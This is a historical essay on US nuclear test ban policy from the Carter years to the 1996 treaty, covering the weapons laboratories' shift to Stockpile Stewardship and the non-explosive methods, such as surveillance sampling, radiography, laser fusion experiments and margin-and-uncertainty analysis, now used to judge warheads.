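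Their argument depended on separating two questions. The first was whether the laboratories could go on improving warheads without tests, and the letter's authors agreed that they could not. The second was whether they could stop existing warheads from getting worse. Here they said that inspectors already found problems almost entirely without nuclear tests, and that laboratories hardly ever needed a test to solve a problem found in this way. There were three safe remedies:

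- make the affected part again to the original specifications
- make it again with a minor change, such as a different protective coating, after experienced people had reviewed the change
- replace the nuclear explosive with a design that the laboratories had already tested and accepted.

On the Polaris case, they wrote that the new nuclear system had been unnecessary because changing the surface treatment on one component would have been enough. On safety rules, they argued that if a regulator banned an old adhesive or beryllium, the few workers concerned could wear sealed plastic suits with their own air supply, and the government could buy a reserve of commercial materials before they disappeared from the market. They considered the cost trivial compared with that of the nuclear forces.

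FAS, which supported a ban, asked Kerr whether past stockpile tests had been required or only desirable. He said people had thought them necessary at the time, and conceded that some might have been a requirement for the Atomic Energy Commission "but not for the country as a whole". His main worry was that, under ordinary pressures, the laboratories might put badly reasoned changes into service and cause serious failures.

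This was a weaker argument than Batzel's. Batzel had said that changes were unavoidable, but Kerr admitted that the danger lay partly in the laboratories' own habit of making them. The critics thought a strict rule against changes would work, though it would mean giving up what many designers enjoyed most. Its success depended less on physics than on whether designers, factories and budget officials would follow it for decades, which nobody had tried.

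The letter came too late to influence the three-year limit. Senator Edward Kennedy released it the day after its delivery and accused Kerr of undercutting the President. Kerr had spoken publicly against Carter's position without clearing his remarks with the rest of the administration. The following year he succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos.

### What else stopped the treaty

Shortening the ban made it harder to defend. In 1978 Carter's arms control officials argued that a ban would discourage proliferation because, in Burr's summary, a country needs a test to gain the full prestige of owning nuclear weapons. But a country that wanted a bomb could wait out a three-year halt. That September the Joint Chiefs questioned whether a treaty of three to five years, with an announced option to resume testing, would do much to prevent proliferation. Both provisions were largely concessions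 to people who, like the Chiefs, worried about reliability.

Verification remained a separate obstacle. In June 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the planned seismic stations would leave a zero-yield ban essentially impossible to verify, and a few days later they acknowledged that they had been overruled. The Soviet Union had agreed in principle to host such stations, which went well beyond its 1963 position. But negotiators still had to agree on who would build the equipment, how quickly it would send data, and how many stations Britain would host. The Soviet Union wanted Britain to accept the same obligations as the two superpowers, and the Chiefs were still objecting to this in September 1979. The old argument that explosions could be muffled also gave the treaty's opponents a reason to doubt any seismic network.

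The Senate was probably a greater obstacle. Carter needed up to 67 votes for a test ban, and in the spring of 1978 he had won approval for the Panama Canal treaties with only 68. He was also negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers, which would need many of the same votes and which his administration gave priority. The Joint Chiefs' support would matter a great deal to SALT II, so Carter had good reason not to fight them over testing at the same time.

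In his 1978 article *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade blamed the delay on doubts about whether the Senate would approve the treaties, lobbying by opponents and Carter's own indecision. He also noted that opponents had shifted their objections from verification to reliability. This helped them, because better seismic stations could address concerns about verification but not about reliability.

Schlesinger had influence because he sat in the cabinet and his department funded the laboratories. He got the directors two hours with the President, which scientists on the other side did not get, and he pressed for the shorter term. But some of Carter's other advisers with weapons backgrounds were more favorable to a ban. Brown said on 2 May that he could support a fixed-term treaty, and from 1979 Herbert York, Livermore's first director, led the American negotiating team. The laboratories' former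 leaders disagreed in 1978, much as they had in 1963.

Worsening relations with Moscow then ended any chance of a quick agreement. Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and Carter asked the Senate to put aside the treaty, which the test ban was supposed to follow. The talks continued into 1980, and the State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists two White House meetings that September about a Soviet nuclear test, one of which also dealt with Afghanistan. Carter lost the election in November, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, did not resume the talks.

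The National Security Archive attributes the stalemate to both the Pentagon's doubts and Cold War pressures, which seems right, and timing connected the two. At the meeting of 12 June 1978, Schlesinger had guessed that a treaty would take 18 to 24 months to enter into force, which meant between December 1979 and June 1980, just as US-Soviet relations collapsed. Every month that officials spent arguing over the length of the ban and the size of permitted experiments made it more likely that a finished treaty would arrive too late. The reliability argument therefore hurt the treaty mainly by weakening and delaying it. There is little reason to think the argument would have defeated a treaty that Carter had signed and sent to a friendly Senate in 1978, but he had no signed treaty and the Senate was not friendly.

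### Kidder and Livermore in 1987

The argument about past defects resumed in the 1980s, when many members of Congress wanted new limits on testing. In 1983 Jack Rosengren, a physicist at a defense contractor, described a series of weapons with faults that had required nuclear tests to find or fix. Ray Kidder, the dissenting Livermore designer, examined the same cases and thought they proved much less than Rosengren claimed. Members of Congress then asked for a fuller study, and in October 1987 Livermore produced two conflicting reports.

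In the official *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*, George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso found that about a third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three quarters of these cases, the laboratories had discovered the problem only because they were still testing. The W80 cruise missile warhead, for example, gave a disappointing yield when its designers tested it at low temperature in the early 1980s.

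In his report *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons During a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*, Kidder accepted that the defects were real but found that most came from designs that the laboratories had put into service without enough testing, many of them around the time of the 1958–1961 moratorium. He thought these defects were a poor guide to the warheads in service in 1987, which had been tested far more thoroughly. He considered those warheads robust enough for the country to trust careful copies without new test explosions.

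The official figures also help explain why Bradbury, Garwin and Mark could be so confident in 1978. In their letter, they wrote that the problems inspectors found hardly ever needed a test. In the Livermore count, only a quarter of the troubled designs, or about one in twelve of all designs, had problems that were found without testing, and the laboratories may have tested some of those repairs out of caution. The three men wrote almost nothing about faults that were in a design from the beginning, which inspectors cannot see and which were the best evidence for the laboratories' case.

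These cases were weaker evidence about aging, which had been the center of Batzel's argument to the Senate. A test that exposes a design flaw shows that the laboratory should have tested more before deployment, not that a fully tested warhead will stop working as it ages or that a factory cannot copy it. The W80 is an awkward case for Kidder, though, because its designers worked in the 1970s, when no moratorium was in force, and still missed an important flaw. Nobody could tell from these records how many similar flaws remained in the stockpile.

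## How the laboratories came to accept a ban, 1992 to 1996

In 1987 Livermore officially argued that the country needed nuclear tests to keep its warheads reliable. In 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that the directors of all three weapons laboratories had assured him it could do so without tests. By then Congress had passed a law that would end American testing in 1996, and officials had designed Stockpile Stewardship to replace testing. The laboratories therefore accepted a ban when they had little chance of keeping their tests, and the main open question was what they would do instead.

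### Fewer weapons and two design laboratories

The end of the Cold War took away most of the laboratories' design work. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl estimate in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (2016) that the United States produced about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types during the Cold War. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush halted production. When he left office in January 1993, the country had some 11,000 warheads, down from a peak of more than 30,000, and had agreed with Russia to cut further.

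The factories were in worse condition than the laboratories. In 1988 the Department of Energy had shut its last reactor for making tritium, a gas used in boosting. Its plant for making pits, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, had also closed. The country could not easily have built a new warhead even if a President had ordered one.

With spending on warheads falling and no new designs on order, officials began to ask why the country needed two design laboratories. In February 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, advised moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere. After the government had settled on stewardship, a Congressional Budget Office paper, *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher 1997), still included an option to do much of that work at only one of the two laboratories. Livermore had more to fear from consolidation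 than Los Alamos, because it was responsible for fewer of the warheads that would remain.

### The 1992 law

The House of Representatives acted first, passing an energy and water spending bill in June 1992 that included a one-year halt to testing. The Bush administration strongly objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, calling underground tests essential to the credibility of the deterrent and warning that a halt would postpone safety improvements.

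Safety had become the main argument for testing. On 3 August Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana read his colleagues a sheet from Livermore, which appears in the Congressional Record. According to the sheet, most of the warheads the country planned to keep lacked two modern features: a chemical explosive that is nearly impossible to set off by accident and a pit that would hold its plutonium in a fuel fire. Adding them would require tests. Livermore also wanted to design a new kind of warhead that kept the explosive and the plutonium apart until after launch.

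Johnston put a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents into the record to show how dangerous the existing warheads were. The list was weaker evidence than he suggested, because in the roughly thirty years it covered, no accident had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, although two had scattered nuclear material widely. The better explosive and pit would have reduced the risk of scattering plutonium, a real benefit but a smaller one than preventing a nuclear explosion.

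Senators Mark Hatfield of Oregon, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine offered an amendment that allowed safety tests for a few years and then stopped all testing. The Senate adopted it by 68 votes to 26, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992). On 2 October, Bush signed the bill containing the amendment. The bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, and a veto would have put that money at risk a month before the presidential election.

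Section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992) set these rules:

- The United States could not test before 1 July 1993.
- It could then conduct up to five tests in each reporting period and 15 in all by the end of September 1996.
- The tests had to be of warheads with modern safety features. The President could add one reliability test per period if he certified that it was vital and Congress did not object.
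- Before any test, the President had to send Congress a plan for achieving a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996, and Congress had 90 days to block his testing program.
- After 30 September 1996 the United States could not test unless a foreign country did so after that date.

Hatfield's original text did not include the exception for foreign tests. That exception lifted the prohibition when India tested in May 1998. The rule is still in the statute book as *10 U.S.C. § 6121*, but since 1998 the US moratorium on testing has depended on presidential decisions.

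The yearly limit was less of a burden than it looks. Johnston understood that the government had planned only four or five tests for that year, nearly all of them for safety. The end date was a much larger change, because it left too little time to train a new designer. Fifteen tests also could not settle the dispute over aging, because the warheads would keep aging long after the last test.

The law did not specify how the laboratories should judge their warheads after 1996. The four-decade argument about whether to stop testing therefore became a more practical one about whether to use the 15 tests the law allowed and what would replace testing.

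### The 1993 review

Clinton ordered a review of both testing and a comprehensive ban soon after taking office in January 1993. Reis (2004) recalls in *Stockpile Stewardship and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* that the National Security Council and the Defense Department wanted to cut the 15 tests to nine, while the President's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to stop testing at once. Hazel O'Leary, the new Secretary of Energy, whose department included the laboratories, did not want to take a position until she understood the subject, so she held a two-day workshop in June.

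One of the people she invited was Victor Reis, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, whom Clinton had nominated to run the Department of Energy's weapons programs. Afterwards she asked him for a note with his views. He argued roughly as follows:

1. The country would probably keep some nuclear weapons for a long time, though nobody had yet defined what they were for.
2. A small number of safety tests would not do much to shape that future arsenal.
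3. The laboratories would, so the real concern was their "health and vitality", which depended mostly on the quality of their staff.
4. To attract good people, a laboratory needed hard problems, stable funding and some freedom in how it worked.
5. A handful of tests would make little difference to recruitment, and keeping weapons working without tests might itself be a hard enough problem to attract good people.

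This was a new answer to the Bethe panel's old worry about what a permanent halt would do to the weapons groups. Reis accepted that a halt could harm the laboratories, but thought a different technical challenge could do some of what tests had done for them. His argument was more about recruitment and morale than the reliability of warheads. Nobody yet knew whether scientists could judge a warhead without testing.

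In a radio address on 3 July, Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994. He told the Department of Energy to stay able to resume testing and to "explore other means" of maintaining confidence in the warheads. The laboratories never carried out any of the 15 tests.

### Reis and the design of stewardship

Reis took up his post in August 1993. He told Spivey (2020) in a Los Alamos interview, *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, that the laboratories had traditionally opposed a comprehensive ban and that he had to get them to accept one, which the President had already chosen to seek.

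Reis asked each director to send a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist to a meeting away from the laboratories. He told them the country would probably not build or test any more new weapons, and would rely on experiments and computer simulation instead. John Immele and John Browne came from Los Alamos, George Miller and Dick Fortner from Livermore, and Roger Hagengruber and Gerry Yonas from Sandia. Miller had helped write Livermore's 1987 report on the need for tests, and he and Browne each later became director of his laboratory. Reis had chosen people whom the rest of the staff would find hard to dismiss to design the substitute for testing.

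The group assumed that the country would keep 1,500 to 5,000 warheads, of much the same types, over the next 20 years. It proposed to study how warheads explode in enough detail to find and fix faults, to advise the President if testing had to resume, and to carry out the tests if it did. It recommended a major new project for each laboratory. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser; Los Alamos would get a machine for taking X-ray pictures of imploding mock pits; and Sandia would get a center for microelectronics and engineering. Each laboratory would also have its own powerful computer. The group expected the whole program to cost about as much as the one it replaced.

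Each of these projects expanded work its laboratory was already doing, as Reis and his co-authors acknowledge. That made the projects quicker to start and more likely to work. It also let each laboratory keep its favorite project, which probably made it easier for the three rivals to agree.

Officials considered a simpler plan of inspecting the warheads closely and remaking worn parts to the original specifications. Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had recommended much the same in 1978, as had Kidder in 1987. Reis and his colleagues judged that the plan would not work without nuclear tests, because most of the factories had closed or stopped working, environmental rules had changed and nobody knew what future missions would require.

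The state of the factories was a strong reason in 1993. But the country needed a working production complex under either plan, and Reis himself told senators in 1997 that about half of the stewardship program went on making replacement parts and modernizing the plants. The two plans therefore differed mostly in how much new science to buy on top of this. Mosher describes a "minimal stewardship" option that would have canceled most of the new research facilities and put more effort into surveillance and replacing aging parts. Like officials in the 1970s, he notes that the laboratories had rarely used tests to study defects. That supports a smaller program, but it leaves open how well designers could judge the rare serious defect without more research.

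Another advantage of the larger program for Reis was that scientists wanted to work on it. He told Spivey that the laboratories "really couldn't help themselves" once they had a hard scientific problem in front of them. A plan to copy old parts exactly would have offered far fewer such problems, and the laboratories might have fought it.

Congress put the program into law that autumn, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. The text, reproduced in *50 USC 2521*, directed the Secretary of Energy to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, including their design. It called for more computing, more experiments above ground and new facilities, and named the National Ignition Facility. It set aside $157.4 million for the first year. The stated purpose, which closely followed the argument in Reis's note, was to preserve skills rather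 than to keep particular warheads working.

Another provision from that period barred spending to stay ready for tests in the atmosphere, which ended one of the 1963 safeguards.

The Defense Department was harder to convince. Its officers pointed out that they always tested aircraft before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ask the laboratory directors in person whether they could maintain the stockpile without tests. Shalikashvili did so and said someone should ask them every year. This became the annual assessment, which gave the directors an official occasion to say that the country needed to test again.

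### How small an explosion to allow

Talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in Geneva in early 1994. For the first 18 months the American negotiators wanted to ban every test with a nuclear yield except hydronuclear experiments with yields of up to about four pounds of TNT. In January 1995 Clinton pledged to press for a permanent ban, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), and his negotiators dropped a proposal for an easy exit after ten years. Because the treaty would have no planned end, unlike the three-year ban Carter had settled for, the size of the permitted explosions mattered more to people who doubted stewardship.

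The agencies argued about this from late May. Robert Bell, Clinton's adviser on defense policy, described the dispute in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). He said all the agencies agreed that the country would not need tests once the stewardship program was fully running, in about ten years, but they disagreed about the years before that. The Defense Department feared that inspectors might find a fault so serious that the laboratories would have to redesign and remake an essential warhead. The laboratories would then want to test the new version at least as far as boosting, which takes a yield of about 500 tons. The department asked for a treaty that would permit such tests in that situation.

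A 500-ton test has about 250,000 times the yield of a hydronuclear experiment, so the two proposals served different purposes. Congress was also divided. The Senate's defense bill that summer authorized a program of hydronuclear experiments, and Exon offered an amendment to remove the program.

Other governments also had to agree, because the Geneva talks worked by consensus. France had wanted a higher limit than the United States, and Russia wanted to keep tests in the range of tens of tons. China said it could accept zero but wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably have objected to any treaty that let the five declared nuclear states keep testing.

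### The JASON report

The Department of Energy had asked the JASON group of outside scientists what tests below one kiloton would be worth. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) presented the conclusions on 4 August, a week before Clinton's decision. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the panel of 14. It included Garwin, who had long argued that the country could do without tests, but also John Richter of Los Alamos and Seymour Sack of Livermore, who had designed warheads for decades. Having weapon designers on the panel made it harder for the laboratories to dismiss.

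The panel examined the remaining warhead types one by one, looking especially at each primary's margin, the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from the primary and the lowest yield the warhead needs. It found all the margins adequate and thought the laboratories could widen them by straightforward steps such as adjusting the boost gas. It based its confidence in the warheads on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them of modern types in the previous 20 years.

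It then considered what the laboratories could learn from tests at each of the proposed limits.

| Largest explosion allowed | Who wanted it in 1995 | What a laboratory could learn | The panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 tons | The US Defense Department | Whether boosting starts in a primary | Useful only if the tests continue indefinitely |
| Up to 100 tons | Russia (tens of tons) | How fission proceeds before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
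| About 4 pounds | US negotiators, until August | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Zero | China; France and the United States from August | How plutonium and other materials behave under pressure | Useful, and worth continuing |

The case for 500 tons was the strongest. If a laboratory fired a rebuilt primary at this yield and the boost gas began to burn, designers could estimate from past results how an identical primary would perform at full yield. But the laboratories would be rebuilding primaries for decades. Tests that were legal for only a few years would improve the theory of boosting but could not check parts made much later. To check those parts, the tests would have to continue, and the treaty would then limit tests instead of banning them.

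This did not fully answer the Defense Department, which was worried about a fault that appeared within the first ten years. The panel replied that, for such a serious fault, the laboratories might have to fire the primary at full yield and ignite the secondary, which would take more than 10 kilotons. In that case a 500-ton limit would be too low, and the country would have to leave the treaty anyway. The panel wrote only that such a large test was "possible", so a 500-ton test might still have settled some cases. Even so, its argument was a good reason not to build the treaty around this exception.

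The panel mostly sided with Kidder on past defects. It found that the faults requiring tests had come mainly from incomplete design work, some of it due to the weaker computers of the time, and it was persuaded that the laboratories had corrected them. It also warned designers against "improvements" that could reduce reliability, advice similar to what Bradbury had given Carter.

The panel's confidence in a test ban depended on a stewardship program, whether or not small tests were allowed. The panel specifically supported the Department of Energy's plan and agreed on the need to attract scientists to a field that had "lost some of its glamor". The laboratories could therefore use the report to defend their budgets, and O'Leary could use it to argue for a ban. The panel relied on the laboratories for its data, but many of the people supplying that data would have liked to keep small tests,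 so the panel had no obvious reason to underrate their value.

### The decision of August 1995

On 10 August France announced that it too would accept a complete ban after a last series of tests in the Pacific. Clinton decided that night to seek a "true zero yield" treaty and announced the decision the next day in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995). Bell explained that officials had seen very little chance of negotiating a 500-ton limit. To address the Pentagon's worry, Clinton promised to consider leaving the treaty if a vital warhead failed.

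The Independent reported that the President had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell denied this and said the agencies had unanimously recommended the final package. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Pentagon asked for 500-ton tests, did not get them, and then appears to have accepted the withdrawal pledge as a substitute. Bell was speaking for the President and had reason to stress the final agreement.

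Clinton attached six safeguards, which define the conditions under which the United States can join the treaty. The International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a State Department fact sheet, gives the wording. In short, the country would:

- **A.** run a science-based Stockpile Stewardship program, with a broad range of continuing experiments
- **B.** maintain modern laboratories and programs that attract and keep scientists
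- **C.** keep the basic ability to resume testing if the treaty no longer bound it
- **D.** improve its monitoring of the treaty through research
- **E.** keep developing its intelligence on foreign nuclear weapons
- **F.** consider withdrawing from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical warhead type.

Four of these updated the promises that President Kennedy made to the Senate in 1963. A commitment to stewardship replaced the one to "vigorous" underground testing, and readiness now meant being prepared to resume underground tests in Nevada instead of atmospheric tests. The commitments to the laboratories and to better detection were much the same. The last two were new.

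Safeguard F mattered most to the directors, because it gave them a formal part in any return to testing. The directors would advise the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, as would the commander of the nuclear forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. If the Secretaries could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a warhead type they considered critical, they would tell the President, who would consult Congress and "would be prepared" to withdraw under the treaty's supreme national interests clause.

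The directors could not force a test. The Secretaries decided which warheads were critical, and the President only promised to be ready to act. But a President would find it politically very hard to ignore a director who reported in writing that a submarine warhead might not work. The laboratories had used this same claim to argue against bans for decades, and the safeguard now gave them an official procedure for making it.

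### What the directors asked for

Clinton said on 11 August that O'Leary and the directors had assured him that "we can meet the challenge of maintaining our nuclear deterrent" without testing "through a science-based stockpile stewardship program". The assurance was conditional on that program. It was also the President's account of what the directors believed, and their departments and budgets depended on him. Reis later described the condition more bluntly, saying he thought the laboratories had been skeptical at first, "but they were willing to give it their best shot if resources were available."

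Clinton publicly accepted the condition, calling on Congress to support the program "over the next decade and beyond" and pledging to work with it to ensure that support. The administration committed itself to a level of funding for the program when he sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, according to Reis (1997), *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs*. Reis also reported that the laboratories had already solved some problems that would once probably have required nuclear tests.

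In August 1995 the government had not yet built the stewardship program's main facilities, and Bell put their completion about ten years away. Reis has acknowledged that nobody had really demonstrated at the time that stewardship would work. The program's results therefore cannot explain why the directors gave their assurance when they did. They may have relied on the large record of past tests, as the JASON panel did, or on their judgment of what the new machines would do. They also had to consider that they would probably lose their tests whatever they said.

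The future of Livermore was still uncertain that summer. Experts disagreed about how many weapons laboratories the country needed, according to a review of the federal laboratories. The American Institute of Physics reported that a University of California panel advised keeping all three weapons laboratories for about ten years, because the science of judging warheads without tests was not yet well developed. The university ran both design laboratories, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but having a second team to check the first was a sensible precaution when neither could test.

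On 25 September Clinton announced that he would keep all three laboratories. In the same statement (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he said of the zero-yield decision that he "was able to make that decision based on assurances" from O'Leary and the directors. O'Leary told reporters that day that a comprehensive ban would require a strong science-based program. The test ban had given Livermore a new reason to exist six weeks after its director helped make the ban possible. The timing fits a trade, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the government needed more independent checking once it gave up tests.

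The main parties gave up and gained the following between 1992 and 1996.

| Party | What it gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | An assurance that the country could do without tests; their remaining claim to small ones | Stewardship, a major project for each laboratory, the survival of all three, and a formal voice on any return to testing |
| Clinton | A promise of long-term funding and a pledge to consider withdrawal | Support that he could show to the Senate, and a position that other countries might accept |
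| Defense Department | Its request for 500-ton tests | A yearly judgment on every warhead type and the withdrawal pledge |
| Supporters of a ban in Congress | Money for the laboratories and for readiness to test in Nevada | An end to testing and a treaty with no permitted yield |

The bargain faced one more challenge in 1996, when Senators Jon Kyl of Arizona and Harry Reid of Nevada tried to loosen the 1992 law's cut-off for American tests. The administration replied, in a letter that Exon read into the Congressional Record, that their amendment was unnecessary and could derail the talks in Geneva. The cut-off stayed in the law. Clinton signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, six days before the cut-off would have taken effect.

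## How warheads are judged without test explosions

Since September 1992, the laboratories have judged American warheads without exploding any. They take sample warheads apart, implode mock pits, shock small amounts of plutonium, run fusion experiments and compare computer codes with old test data. They also replace aging parts.

Two panels of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have reviewed this work favorably. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that confidence in the warheads already had a better technical basis than when testing stopped. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found the laboratories better equipped than the first panel had expected. Both panels added that these gains would last only if the government kept funding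 the work.

### Taking sample warheads apart

A modern warhead has about 6,000 parts. According to the 2002 panel, inspectors withdrew 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random every two years. They wanted a 90% chance of finding any flaw that affected at least a tenth of the warheads of that type. If one warhead in ten has a flaw, the chance that all 22 in the sample lack it is 0.9²², or about 10%.

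Rare flaws are harder to catch. A flaw in 2% of the warheads would turn up in a given sample only about 36% of the time, but the chance rises to about 89% over ten years of sampling.

Inspectors cut up one warhead of each type a year to examine its nuclear parts. Engineers run functional tests on the non-nuclear parts of about 70% of the sampled warheads. They rebuild the rest with instruments in place of the nuclear parts and flight-test them on missiles or as bombs. The CTBT permits all of this.

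The laboratories calculate their formal reliability figures entirely from the non-nuclear parts, assuming that the primary and secondary will always give the specified yield if everything around them works. That assumption is the designers' judgment, and test explosions never measured it. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories fired about one stockpile weapon a year, and all but two were newly made, so those tests showed very little about aging.

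The inspection program began in 1958, mainly to find production defects. By 2012 the National Research Council was "gravely concerned" that the program was not supplying the data designers would need to judge aging. Annual spending on inspection had fallen from $195 million to $158 million between 2007 and 2009, while the laboratories were completing some of their largest new machines. The 2002 panel had warned against letting the machines crowd out this basic work. The White House later promised more money, but the decline suggests that routine inspection is easily cut when budgets are tight.

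### Imploding mock pits and real plutonium

When inspectors find that a part has changed, designers need to know whether the change matters. One way to test a primary is a hydrodynamic experiment, in which real explosives crush a mock pit. The mock pit contains a plutonium substitute that cannot sustain a chain reaction, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Under enough shock, the metal flows like a liquid.

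At Los Alamos, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility (DARHT) takes X-ray pictures of the implosion from two directions at right angles. The first X-ray machine began operating in 1999, and scientists first used both in one experiment in December 2009. The second view matters because an implosion that looks round from one side can be lopsided from another. Scientists can follow the mock pit almost to the moment when a real weapon would explode, and compare the position of each part with what their codes predicted.

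But a substitute metal does not behave exactly like plutonium, so the laboratories run subcritical experiments on real plutonium underground in Nevada. NNSA is building two machines to get more data from these experiments. Scorpius will take X-ray pictures of the plutonium as it implodes. Zeus will send in a pulse of neutrons so that physicists can measure how fast the reaction dies away and work out from that how close k came to 1.

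The machines are behind schedule, and in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) JASON's outside scientists urged NNSA to start using them before fiscal year 2030 if possible and no later than 2035. Until they are in use, the most detailed pictures of late implosion will mostly show substitutes for plutonium.

### Fusion experiments at Livermore

The National Ignition Facility, which Livermore opened in 2009, fires 192 laser beams into a gold-lined cylinder a few millimeters across. The beams heat the cylinder's walls, which give off X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium until the fuel fuses. A warhead's secondary also uses X-rays to compress fusion fuel, although on a far larger scale.

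The goal was ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction heats the fuel enough to keep itself going. The 2012 panel reported that Livermore hoped to reach it within two years, but it took about ten. TechSpot reported that a shot in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, more energy than the laser had delivered to the target.

| Date | Fusion energy (megajoules) | What was new |
|---|---|---|
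| December 2022 | 3.15 | First ignition |
| July 2023 | 3.88 | A record at the time |
| February 2024 | 5.2 | A record at the time |
| February 2025 | 5.0 | A redesigned capsule |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | The same design with a better-made target; still the record in late 2026 |
| June 2025 | 2.4 | Windows in the cylinder that let X-rays out |
| October 2025 | 3.6 | Plutonium samples in the path of the neutrons |

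The results from 2024 on come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Livermore redesigned the capsule's carbon shell, which contains a little tungsten to keep the fuel from heating too early. *Scientists increased the yield* (in Russian, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза*, 2026) explains that the old tungsten layer had sharp edges. Simulations showed these edges could make the shell mix with the fuel. Livermore's scientists made the amount of tungsten rise and fall gradually, and got up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the closest comparable shot with the old design.

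In the record shot, the laser delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target, which released 8.6 megajoules, about four times as much. That ratio leaves out the far larger energy that the laser system consumes. The energy released equals that of about four and a half pounds of TNT, slightly more than the four pounds that American negotiators had wanted to allow for hydronuclear experiments. The US reading of the CTBT permits the laser shots because the fuel capsule involves no fission chain reaction.

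Ignition is used directly to check whether warheads would survive a nearby nuclear explosion, such as one set off by a missile defense. Underground tests once supplied the radiation for some of these checks. In October 2025 Livermore exposed gram-sized plutonium samples to fusion neutrons. One sample came from an old W87 pit and one from a new pit that Los Alamos had made for the W87-1, an updated version of that warhead. Brunton (2026) told the facility's users in *National Ignition Facility Update* that an ignition shot had supported the W87-1's certification for survivability.

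The June 2025 shot had a related purpose. *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes how a team led by Los Alamos cut windows in the cylinder so that X-rays could reach test materials outside. This was risky because the smallest loss of energy could have prevented ignition.

This makes the facility useful, but the laboratories did not need ignition to keep judging their warheads. Their directors had been giving the President yearly judgments since 1996, long before any capsule ignited. The 2002 panel had advised against making confidence in the warheads depend on the big machines meeting their goals.

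Debris has also damaged the facility's optics, and Livermore has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton, the facility's director, blamed late funding for repairs. NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules in April 2026. Livermore expects to finish the upgrade in 2032 and then to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy.

### Computer codes and old test data

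Designers use computer codes to relate the results of these experiments to a whole warhead. As they did in the years of testing, they check a code against old test shots and adjust it to fit. They then use it to predict the outcomes of new experiments, and finally to calculate how an aged or altered warhead would perform.

Aging made this harder, because cracks and corrosion usually appear on one side of a part, and a two-dimensional calculation cannot represent them properly. The laboratories therefore needed three-dimensional codes and much faster computers. By 2012 designers had about a hundred thousand times as much computing power as in the mid-1990s.

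Agreement with old tests proves little if designers have adjusted the code to produce it. Supporters of stewardship have two good replies to this objection. Experiments such as those at DARHT test the code against results it was not adjusted to match. Designers also extrapolated when they could still test warheads, since they never tested one over its full range of temperatures and other conditions, and they filled the gaps with much cruder codes.

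Livermore's laser experiments give reasons both to doubt and to trust calculations of fusion. The laboratory's scientists expected ignition years before they achieved it, but simulations later led them to a better capsule.

JASON touched on the same worry in March 2026, warning that some statistical analyses of plutonium aging were "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when they relied on old data collected for other purposes. It wanted outside reviewers to check such work before officials acted on it. Old tests are a good guide to a warhead that closely resembles the ones the laboratories fired, but they become a poorer guide as the differences grow.

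### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began to express their judgments in a common form called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO reported that by 2006 NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying warheads.

For each critical step in the explosion, designers estimate how well the warhead will perform and the lowest performance that would still be enough. Then:

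- M, the margin, is the best estimate minus the lowest acceptable value.
- U, the uncertainty, is how far off those two numbers could be.

The warhead passes that step if M/U is above 1, but designers want the ratio to be well above 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers expect a primary to yield 8 kilotons and its secondary needs at least 5, so M is 3. The designers could be wrong by 1.2 kilotons about the primary's yield and by 0.9 about what the secondary needs. If those errors are independent, a standard way to combine them is √(1.2² + 0.9²), which gives U = 1.5. M/U is then 2, and the primary passes comfortably.

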